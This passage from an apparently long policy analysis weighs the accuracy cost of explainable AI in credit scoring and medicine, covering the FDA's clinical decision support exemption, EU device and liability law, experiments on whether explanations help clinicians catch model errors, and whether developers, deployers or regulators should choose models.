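Koklev concludes that constraints cause almost no loss of accuracy on large datasets and the most on smaller ones with many constraints. The results on large datasets support the first claim well, but the second depends mainly on the Polish companies, which differ from the other cases in several ways. The German dataset is the smallest, but its loss was small and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

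The Polish result also shows why a lender should check more than AUC. The constrained models still ranked companies fairly well, but their probabilities were much less accurate. A bank that used the models only to decide whom to refuse might hardly notice, but one that used them to set interest rates could charge many borrowers the wrong rate.

In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025), Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, both of the Bank of Spain, and their colleagues used Lending Club data to compare XGBoost with and without constraints, and looked at whose predictions changed. A later account, *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* by de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, describes the loss of accuracy as a difference in the second decimal. That appears larger than the loss Koklev found on loans from the same platform, so the choice of inputs and constraints may matter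 as much as the source of the data.

The constraints pulled everyone's predicted risk towards the average. Risk estimates fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, which helps explain why the constrained model was less accurate. The constrained model gave higher estimates to some borrowers whom the original model had rated as low-risk, often younger people with higher incomes.

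Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit, but the effect depends on the lender's cut-off. Suppose the average risk is 20% and the constraints move estimates towards it. A strict lender with a cut-off of 10% would refuse someone whose estimate rose from 9% to 11%, while a lender with a cut-off of 30% would approve someone whose estimate fell from 32% to 29%. The constraints could therefore reduce lending at a cautious bank and increase it at a subprime lender, unless they adjusted their cut-offs.

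## Explaining medical AI

A US lender has to give reasons for refusing credit whatever model it uses, but a developer of medical software can sometimes choose between explaining the software to doctors and submitting it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If doctors can check the basis for the software's recommendations, and the software meets three other conditions, US law doesn't treat it as a medical device and the FDA doesn't review it before sale. Otherwise it is a device, and the developer generally has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and performs well, which is possible even if the software is a black box.

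### The four conditions

Congress created the exemption in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA sets out how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 29 January. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences.
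2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes much of medical AI, however explainable it is. A network that reads scans is a device even if it explains every result perfectly. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device.

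### What counts as reviewable

For the fourth condition, the FDA asks for less than an interpretable model. It recommends that the developer describe, in plain language, who the software is for, what data it needs, how the developer built it and how well it did in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. The developer can give "AI/ML techniques" as the general method, as long as the description has enough detail for the intended user. The same recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software.

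One of the FDA's examples of reviewable software suggests treatments for kidney failure. It names the clinical guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's data match their criteria, so a doctor can check its suggestions against the guidelines.

In another example, a tool that suggests what to do after a mammogram fails the fourth condition. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and says clearly what it is for. Doctors have time to think about its advice, but they can't see which parts of the patient's record it used or which variables most influenced the recommendation. They also don't know enough about the data to judge whether the results would hold for their own patients.

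The developer might be able to fix these problems without replacing the model by disclosing the inputs, describing the data properly and adding a SHAP list of the most important variables for each patient. But the FDA doesn't say how faithful to the model such a list has to be. As with the two loan models, the same list can describe models that work differently, so a doctor could review the stated basis for a recommendation and still misunderstand how the model reached it.

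Under the exemption, an explanation also replaces the regulator's check on accuracy. The FDA recommends that exempt software come with a description of its clinical studies, but the agency doesn't have to examine those studies before doctors start using the software. A mediocre tool that doctors can review may therefore reach hospitals sooner than an excellent one that they can't.

### What changed from 2022

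The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and reissued the new version later that month. The main change concerns the third condition. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency is more willing to accept software that makes a single recommendation instead of offering several options. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. The FDA still considers such software to fail the third condition, so the developer depends on the agency's choice not to enforce the rules. A later administration could reverse that choice without changing the law.

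Urgency still makes the FDA much more likely to regulate software as a device. The agency would not regulate a tool that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same tool predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it would be a device. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when they have no time to consider anything else. An analysis in the National Law Review notes that the FDA added new wording on urgency and automation to its discussion of the fourth condition, and warns that "time-critical" could describe a great deal of health care.

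### A sepsis alert on both routes

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Suppose a developer wants to sell an alarm that watches patients' records and alerts a doctor when sepsis looks likely. It has built two versions and tested them on 10,000 hospital admissions, 500 of which involved sepsis. (These figures are illustrative.)

| | Black box | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
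| Sepsis cases caught | 400 | 375 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 100 | 125 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The developer first considers the exemption from device regulation. The FDA specifically lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. Explaining the alarm better wouldn't change this, so neither the black box nor the scorecard qualifies for the exemption, even though a doctor could read the scorecard's points in a few seconds.

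To qualify, the developer would have to sell a different product. Before a patient goes home, this product could estimate their risk of a serious infection over the next 90 days and suggest options such as an earlier check-up. If it used individual test results and showed what had raised the estimate, it would resemble a tool the FDA is willing to leave unregulated, which estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. But it wouldn't alert anyone to a patient who was deteriorating that night.

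So the alarm has to go through device review. The developer can submit either version, with evidence that it is safe and effective for its stated use. The scorecard's readability might help doctors use it properly, but it no longer exempts the alarm from review. The black box catches 25 more patients than the scorecard without raising more false alarms, so the developer has good reason to submit it. Machine-learning tools can pass this review. In 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, to help doctors identify sepsis.

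US device law therefore rewards explainability mainly where doctors have time to use it. For emergencies, it relies on testing. London recommended roughly the same approach for all diagnosis, and the citizens' juries preferred it for strokes.

### What hospitals must be told

The federal government also certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. They include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the attributes cover unsuitable uses of the tool, and that users must be able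 to reach a plain-language description on screen or through a link.

The attributes describe the tool as a whole, so they wouldn't tell a doctor why the alarm went off for a particular patient. They are more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy or keep a tool. For example, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of health record software, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figures in Epic's own documents. A hospital can discover such a problem only if it knows what the developer claimed and compares that with its own results.

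In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5. From 28 December, the rule ends the requirement for source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that developers will no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor a model's performance. The estimated $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, which also removes many requirements unrelated to AI.

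The blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises the dispute. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal non-discrimination rule already dealt with the safety of algorithms. Most public comments on the subject opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety were the main readers, so it mattered little that doctors on a ward ignored the information.

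That objection is strong, but the loss will vary by tool. The developer of the sepsis alarm will still have to give the FDA evidence of how well it works. The developer of an exempt tool still has a reason to describe its data and studies, because the fourth condition depends on doctors being able to review them. But no one has to check that description in advance, and a hospital that wants all 31 facts will have to demand them in its contract.

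Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule a tool, citing the example of a Medicare pilot that uses AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. This doesn't prove that the software was wrong in those cases, since it may have been meant to refer doubtful cases to reviewers, but without the records nobody could have asked whether it was.

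### The EU's device rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally a medical device, whether or not a doctor can check its reasoning. Developers therefore can't avoid review by explaining their software. Most such software needs approval from a notified body, and the requirements get stricter the more harm a mistake could do. A sepsis alarm would probably fall into one of the two highest risk classes, because a missed case can be fatal.

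The developer must provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended, but the regulation does not specifically require explanations of individual results. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require developers to be transparent with hospitals, but its right to an explanation does not cover most patients.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes

The American exemption is based on the assumption that doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge, from written cases and chest X-rays, whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' sudden breathing failure. Some cases came with predictions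 from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased to rely on something irrelevant, such as the patient's age. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

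| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps didn't significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, but the uncertainty is large. They could have made clinicians up to 7 points more accurate or up to 3 points less. A heat map is also a weak explanation. It shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not how, and a busy clinician may not realise that a highlighted area has nothing to do with pneumonia.

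Later experiments have also been discouraging. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice attributed to an AI system. Some physicians saw the relevant part of the X-ray marked, and others saw typical images from the system's training data. Marking the X-ray made correct advice more convincing but did not help physicians reject wrong advice. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw marked X-rays were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

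Explanations can also increase trust more than they increase accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that justified its answers with the features dermatologists look for. Dermatologists averaged 66.2% accuracy alone, 72.3% with the system's answers and 73.2% once they also saw its explanations. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance, but the explanations made the dermatologists more confident and more trusting. That helps when the system is right, but it could also lead them to accept its mistakes.

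Reasons written by a language model raise the same concern. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. All had received 20 hours of training on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This half scored 73.3%, and the other half scored 84.9%. The trial shows how easily errors can mislead trained doctors, but it doesn't show whether better reasons would have protected them, because it didn't compare different explanations.

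None of these experiments tested the FDA's best example, software that matches a patient's data to a published guideline. A doctor can check that software's advice against the guideline itself, whereas a heat map provides no independent source to check. The exemption is therefore easier to defend for guideline software than for a machine learning model with a list of important variables. The experiments also used written cases, with no patient to examine or colleague to ask. Mistakes may be easier to catch on a real ward, or harder when staff are rushed.

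### The pneumonia case and the accuracy cost

Explanations may do more good before anyone uses a model on patients. The best-known case is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. In the 1990s, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 on the pneumonia records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers found the asthma pattern in another model, made of readable rules, that they had trained on the same data. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they didn't know what else it had learned, so they considered it too risky and chose logistic regression.

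Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used an additive model that could also combine pairs of facts, an early form of the EBM in the benchmarks above. It showed the asthma pattern as a separate term, which doctors could see and remove. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, probably for the same reason. They tested it on the pneumonia records and on a much larger set used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

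| AUC | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted ensemble | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On the pneumonia records, the readable model was more accurate than either black box and roughly matched the old neural network. On the other dataset, it was negligibly less accurate than the boosted ensemble. A better interpretable model had largely removed the need to choose between accuracy and explainability that researchers faced in the 1990s.

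These scores also show why measured accuracy can be misleading. Removing the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC on the pneumonia records, because those records reflect that intensive care, but it would make the model safer for deciding whom to send home. A regulator that accepted the model with the best score on past data could therefore approve the more dangerous version.

Readability has limits too. The second dataset had almost 4,000 inputs per patient, and no doctor would check 4,000 curves. Doctors also have to recognise when a pattern is wrong. They know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they might accept a false pattern that sounded plausible.

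Other clinical data suggest the loss of accuracy from using an explainable model is often small. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for medical predictions. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage in AUC on average. In the others it appeared to do better, which suggests poor study design had exaggerated the loss. The review predates the foundation models that now perform best on tabular data, and it offers little evidence about scans or language models.

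### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Some of the largest gains in medical accuracy now come from language models. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The test included 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

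The system starts with little information and works step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes how one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

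In one case from that paper, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working without the panel identified antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong, at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons found in hospitals, asked about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

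Patients could lose out if a hospital rejected such a system only because nobody could explain it. In 1,000 cases as hard as those in the study, the system would reach 470 more correct diagnoses than generalists working alone with reference materials. But hospitals can also call in specialists, whom the study didn't include. The earlier paper acknowledges that none of the journal's cases involved a healthy patient, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

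The study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring explainability, because it compared the system with physicians, not with an explainable system. No scorecard could interview a patient and choose among thousands of diagnoses. The published scores also don't show whether doctors who read the panel's discussion would notice when the panel is wrong, which happens in 17% of hard cases. The discussion is readable, but the experiments with hints showed that a language model's written reasons can leave out what determined its answer.

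The test results are better evidence than the discussion. A doctor can see that the blood result in the hand sanitiser case supports the diagnosis, regardless of how the system came to order the test. This check works only for diagnoses that a test can confirm, and it wouldn't reveal a disease that the system never considered.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. If Microsoft later sold the system, how the FDA regulated it would depend on how people used it. The agency is willing to leave unregulated software that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, provided the doctor can review the basis for the suggestions and the decision isn't urgent. A version that read scans itself, handled emergencies or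 advised patients directly would count as a medical device.

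## Leaving the choice to developers or deployers

Laws on data protection, credit and medicine require some explanations and rule out some systems. Within those limits, the company that develops or deploys a system usually decides how much accuracy to give up for explainability. The case for trusting either one depends on what it knows, what it gains, who bears the consequences of its mistakes, and whether anyone can make it correct them.

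### The case for and against developers

The developer is in the best position to look for a simpler model, because it has the training data, the specialists and the results of everything it has already tried. It can also spread the cost across its customers. Suppose a thorough search for an accurate scorecard costs €300,000. A developer that sells to 100 lenders has to recover €3,000 from each, while the lenders would spend €30 million in total if each ran its own search. The shared scorecard might fit each lender's applicants slightly less well than one built for that lender, but most small lenders would never pay for their own search.

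The developer also knows how far to trust the measured accuracy gap, because it knows how much work went into the scorecard. A customer can't tell that from the finished product.

A developer that sells its model has a reason to stop searching early for a simple one. Competitors can easily copy a scorecard that fits on one page, so a developer that finds one may have little left to charge for. Secrecy protects the product, but it also keeps customers from checking it. Some countries require banks to have independent experts validate their models, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that suppliers may be reluctant to explain how a model works or was trained.

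Developers also gain more from accuracy than from explanations. Buyers can easily compare two accuracy figures, but the quality of explanations is hard to judge, and much of the benefit of explanations goes to refused applicants, who aren't the developer's customers. A model may also be less accurate in use than advertised, as the University of Michigan's hospital found with Epic's sepsis model.

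Selling one product into many settings creates another problem. The citizens' juries accepted an opaque system for matching kidneys but mostly wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice, so no single balance would suit a company that sells the same software to hospitals and employers. The developer of a general-purpose language model may not know what the task will be, in which case it cannot measure how much accuracy would be lost on it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an observation by Singapore's financial regulator that banks can use generative AI for a wider range of work than conventional models, and that for some of it they have no ready set of correct answers to test against.

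The developer bears little of the harm its mistakes cause. If its credit model is bad, the lender loses money and has to answer to its supervisor, and applicants lose loans. The developer may lose a customer, but that threat is weaker when customers have few alternatives. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that the top three model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier.

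### Deployers and the models they buy

A deployer knows who its applicants are, what each kind of mistake costs it, and what people ask when it turns them down. It also knows which explanations its staff can use. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, describe a bank developer who showed colleagues SHAP charts for a new credit model. The colleagues couldn't follow the charts because they were used to regression coefficients, so the developer had to label each input's effect by hand as linear, inverse or complex. An outside supplier would probably not have known to do this.

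Under the GDPR, US credit law and Article 86 of the AI Act, the duty to explain decisions to the people affected also falls mainly on deployers. British financial firms likewise remain responsible for managing the risks of systems they buy. It therefore makes some sense to let the company that must explain a decision choose a model it can explain.

The main objection is that many deployers choose between products they don't understand. Of the firms in the 2024 survey that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the technology, largely because they used models they had bought, and 34% said they understood it completely. In the next survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge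 of the systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead.

The surveys behind these figures cover every use of AI, and the largest category is operations and IT, so they don't show that lenders buy half their credit models. Firms also rated their own understanding, and they judged a system's importance partly by its effect on their own finances. Hiring gives more cause for concern, because in 2024 suppliers provided 65% of the AI that financial firms used in human resources, the highest share of any business area.

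A deployer can learn a lot about a purchased model without seeing its internal workings. A bank can run the model on past borrowers and compare the results with those of a scorecard its own analysts built, a kind of check that the new US guidance for banks accepts. This would show roughly how much accuracy the scorecard gives up. But the bank needs analysts and good records, and it still wouldn't learn which simpler models the supplier had tried. Even large firms struggle with this kind of oversight. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents said they had difficulty applying their rules on model risk to suppliers' models. After talking to about 140 firms, the FCA called it a "challenge" for them to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fits their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

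Financial authorities disagree about what a bank should do with a purchased model it can't fully examine. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's guidelines let the bank rely on the best information available, while under the United Arab Emirates' guidelines it should treat a model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for use. The stricter rule gives suppliers a strong reason to explain their products. But if suppliers still refused, banks that couldn't build their own models would have to do without the purchased ones, even where those were much more accurate.

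### How finance professionals rank explainability

Between April and November 2025, Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty people, mostly from banks and companies that supply AI. Each person ranked accuracy, compliance with regulation, ease of understanding, cost and speed by importance. They then explained their ranking and described when they would change it.

The interviewees mostly treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anyone would consider it. Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted. Ease of understanding determined whether colleagues would use a system and could defend its results, and a few interviewees were willing to lose some performance for it. Cost and speed limited what was practical. For example, one interviewee noted that searching for counterfactual explanations takes a great deal of computation when the model is large.

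This is some evidence that deployers don't simply pursue accuracy, but weaker evidence that they care about explaining decisions to applicants. When interviewees talked about explanations, they often had auditors, regulators or their own colleagues in mind. One said explainability was "for the regulator mostly", and another, who certifies AI systems, said a system without it would not get approval. If these views are typical, leaving the choice to deployers works only as well as the regulation they face.

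A case from Asia supports this reading. A bank used a black box to pre-approve customers for credit cards, based partly on unusual data such as how often they logged in to its app and used cash machines. Its credit card base grew by 40%. An interviewee from an AI supplier said that local regulation was weak and that people seldom asked how a model works. The new cardholders presumably benefited from the black box, so weak regulation didn't harm everyone. But the study has no evidence from customers who weren't pre-approved.

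Beliefs about regulation can also make deployers more cautious than the rules require. Two interviewees at one bank said that European supervisors don't allow black boxes in decision-making. Yet Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital requirements, one of the most closely supervised tasks in banking. This doesn't disprove the interviewees' claim, because not all machine learning is opaque, but a bank that wrongly believed black boxes were banned could give up accuracy unnecessarily.

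The study can't show how common any of these views are. Evite and colleagues recruited participants, most of whom worked in Europe, through their own network and referrals, and chose not to analyze the rankings statistically. They also couldn't check what participants told them, and participants may have been reluctant to mention abandoned projects or compliance problems.

### When the lender gains and its applicants lose

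A lender that builds its own model doesn't depend on a supplier, but its interests can still conflict with those of its applicants. Suppose a complex model would save a lender €2 million a year in defaults and cost it €0.5 million in compliance. The model also wrongly rejects some applicants, who lose €3 million between them because they can't find out what went wrong and contest it. (These figures are illustrative.)

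| € million a year | Lender | Wrongly rejected applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults avoided | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Compliance | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Errors nobody can contest | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Result | +1.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 |

The lender adopts the model because it gains €1.5 million, although the net result for everyone, including the lender, is a loss of €1.5 million. The lender may understand the model perfectly and break no rule. More knowledge wouldn't change its decision, because the applicants' loss doesn't appear in its accounts.

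The lender might not have to give up the model to avoid this result. Suppose that for another €0.8 million a year it could explain each refusal and have staff review disputed ones, which would reduce the applicants' loss to €0.5 million. There would then be an overall gain of €0.2 million. But the lender's own gain would fall from €1.5 million to €0.7 million, so it would have no financial reason to make these changes.

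Real conflicts may be milder. Lenders also lose money by refusing good borrowers, and some rejected applicants will find a similar loan elsewhere. Lenders' and borrowers' interests can even coincide, as they did in FinRegLab's simulation of a cautious lender. The earlier example shows that a well-informed lender can make a choice that is bad overall, but not how often this happens.

### Making companies pay for the harm

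One remedy is to leave the choice with companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. A lender, for example, would then have to count applicants' losses as its own costs, and no official would need to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

The remedy works only if enough of the loss comes back to the lender. Let $p$ be the share of the applicants' losses that it has to pay. In millions of euros, its yearly gain is

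$$1.5 - 3p \ \text{ without reviews}, \qquad 0.7 - 0.5p \ \text{ with reviews}$$

If $p$ is 10%, the lender gains €1.2 million without reviews and €0.65 million with them, so it still won't offer them. It gains more with reviews only once $p$ exceeds 32%. If reviews were impossible, the lender would keep the model until $p$ reached 50%.

Medical negligence law shows how courts could make a company or a professional weigh accuracy against explainability. A doctor whose treatment falls below the accepted standard of care can be liable for the harm it causes. That standard rises as evidence from real clinics accumulates, though hospitals don't have to buy every improved machine right away. A doctor could therefore be sued for relying on a bad model and, eventually, for failing to use a good one.

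On one reading of German and US law, this standard already has consequences for the choice of model:

- If an explainable model is as accurate as a black box, the doctor must use the explainable one.
- If the black box is more accurate and doctors can recognise its mistakes from their general medical knowledge, they should use the black box.
- If doctors need an explanation to recognise mistakes, they should use the explainable model, even if it is less accurate.
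- Doctors may use a black box whose benefits outweigh its risks, but they generally have no duty to use it.

In the sepsis example, the black box missed 100 cases and the scorecard 125. Suppose doctors can read the scorecard and see that missing test results have lowered some patients' scores, so they catch 40 of the cases it missed, but only 10 of those the black box missed. The scorecard then leaves 85 cases undetected and the black box 90, so a hospital could defend choosing the scorecard.

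This reading depends on explanations helping doctors notice mistakes. The X-ray experiments give little support for that, at least for explanations added to a black box. A court that took this evidence seriously might favour accuracy more often than the reading suggests.

Negligence law offers much less protection to a refused loan applicant, who usually has no contract with the lender. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract.

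Opacity in an AI system can hurt whichever side has the burden of proof in a lawsuit. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024) considers a manufacturer that must show that its AI system followed the law. If it used a deep neural network, the manufacturer can't explain the system's decision without extensive analysis afterwards, which may be inconclusive. A manufacturer with this burden has a good reason to build explainable systems. Usually, though, the injured person has the burden of proof, so the opacity protects the manufacturer.

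### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes opacity riskier for developers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

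Under the directive's disclosure rule, someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

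Even with the evidence, a patient may be unable to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows they are likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose a dialysis patient suffers permanent injury after the black-box alarm misses her sepsis. One missed case doesn't prove a defect, since the developer has said that the alarm misses 100 cases in 500. But the disclosed test results show that it missed 20 of the 40 dialysis patients with sepsis and only 80 of the other 460. She can argue that the alarm is probably defective for patients like her and that nobody can trace how it processed her results. If the court agrees, the developer has to show otherwise, even though it can't explain the model either. With the scorecard,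 both sides could see which points she received and whether a missing blood test caused the error.

The developer still has a reason to value accuracy, because fewer missed cases should mean fewer claims. At an average of €20,000 in claims per case, the black box's 100 missed cases would cost the developer €2 million. The scorecard misses 125, so it is cheaper only if being able to explain what happened reduces the average to less than €16,000. In the best case, then, liability makes the developer weigh accuracy against explainability based on the harm to patients, and the developer can change its choice when better models appear.

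The directive doesn't do this for loans or jobs. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough by themselves, so the applicants in the earlier example can't use it to recover their €3 million. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so a hospital or bank that only uses a product normally falls outside it.

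Rejected applicants have to rely on other laws. The GDPR, for example, allows people to claim compensation for breaches of its rules, including those on explanations, but they must show that the breach harmed them.

### Harm that appears late or never

The most serious objection to relying on liability is that it applies only after harm has occurred, and only if someone can show it. Harm can be shown when a hospital alarm misses sepsis, because the patient becomes visibly ill and the records show that the alarm didn't go off. But a loan applicant who is wrongly refused never gets the chance to repay, so neither she nor the lender finds out that the refusal was a mistake. Similarly, a rejected job candidate can't prove that he would have done the job well. If the company gives no useful explanation, these people may not suspect an error.

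Applicants who do suspect a mistake may decide that a claim isn't worth the trouble. If the €3 million loss is split evenly among 1,000 applicants, each loses €3,000, which could be less than the cost of a lawyer and an expert. A group action would reduce the cost per person, but the applicants would still need evidence that the lender had wrongly refused them. If one in five discovers the mistake and half of those win full compensation, the lender pays for 10% of the harm, far below the 32% at which it would start to offer reviews.

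Legal delays weaken the incentive further. More than five years after the Austrian phone customer CK won her first ruling under the GDPR, her case was still before a court. A lender that replaced its model every year would have done so several times by then. Compensation may also come too late to restore what someone has lost, such as a house that someone else has since bought.

Defenders of liability can reply that it works mostly through fear of future claims. An insurer may ask how a product works before covering it, and a developer may look for a simpler model if one large judgment could ruin the company. This is plausible for the sepsis alarm, where the injuries are severe and easier to trace, but much less so for the lender, which can expect to pay €0.3 million a year in compensation and still gain €1.2 million by keeping the model and offering no reviews.

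## Letting regulators set the limits

A lender that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm it causes has little reason to change its model. A regulator doesn't have to wait for the harm. It can set conditions before the lender assesses its first applicant, and it has four main ways to do so:

- require an interpretable model for certain decisions
- allow a complex model only if the company shows why a simpler one won't do
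- set a standard of explainability, and grant exceptions with safeguards to models that perform clearly better
- allow any model and audit it

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) points out that regulators can test an algorithm before it is used, which they can rarely do with human decisions. Nobody can write down a loan officer's judgement in full and test it before the officer starts work. A model is finished before the lender uses it, so a regulator can run it on test cases and refuse to approve it. A flat ban on black boxes doesn't use such tests, because it applies before anyone has trained a model or knows how much accuracy will be lost.

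### Rudin's rule

Rudin proposed a more selective rule that would bar companies from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed as well. If the lender's scorecard and its black box each made 1,500 mistakes, the lender would have to use the scorecard, and applicants would get reasons for its decisions without any loss of accuracy. If she is right that interpretable models often perform as well on tables of meaningful facts, the rule could remove many of the black boxes used on such data.

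She argues for compulsion on the grounds that companies profit from complexity. In *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, an article from the Australian analytics association IAPA, she describes a prisoner who serves years too long because of a data-entry mistake in an overly complicated risk score. The company that built the score profits from its complexity, so it has little incentive to be careful. She sees similar problems in the credit rating agencies that priced mortgages in 2008.

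Rudin also offers a weaker version, which would let a company use a black box if it reported how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. The lender would report both figures, 1,500 and 1,600, and others could judge whether 100 fewer mistakes justified using the black box. This would fill the gap in the AI Act's documentation rules, which don't expressly require such figures.

Read literally, the stronger rule stops applying if the black box is even slightly more accurate, so the lender could keep a black box that prevented 100 mistakes, or only one. The rule prevents opacity that brings no gain in accuracy, but it doesn't weigh accuracy against explanations.

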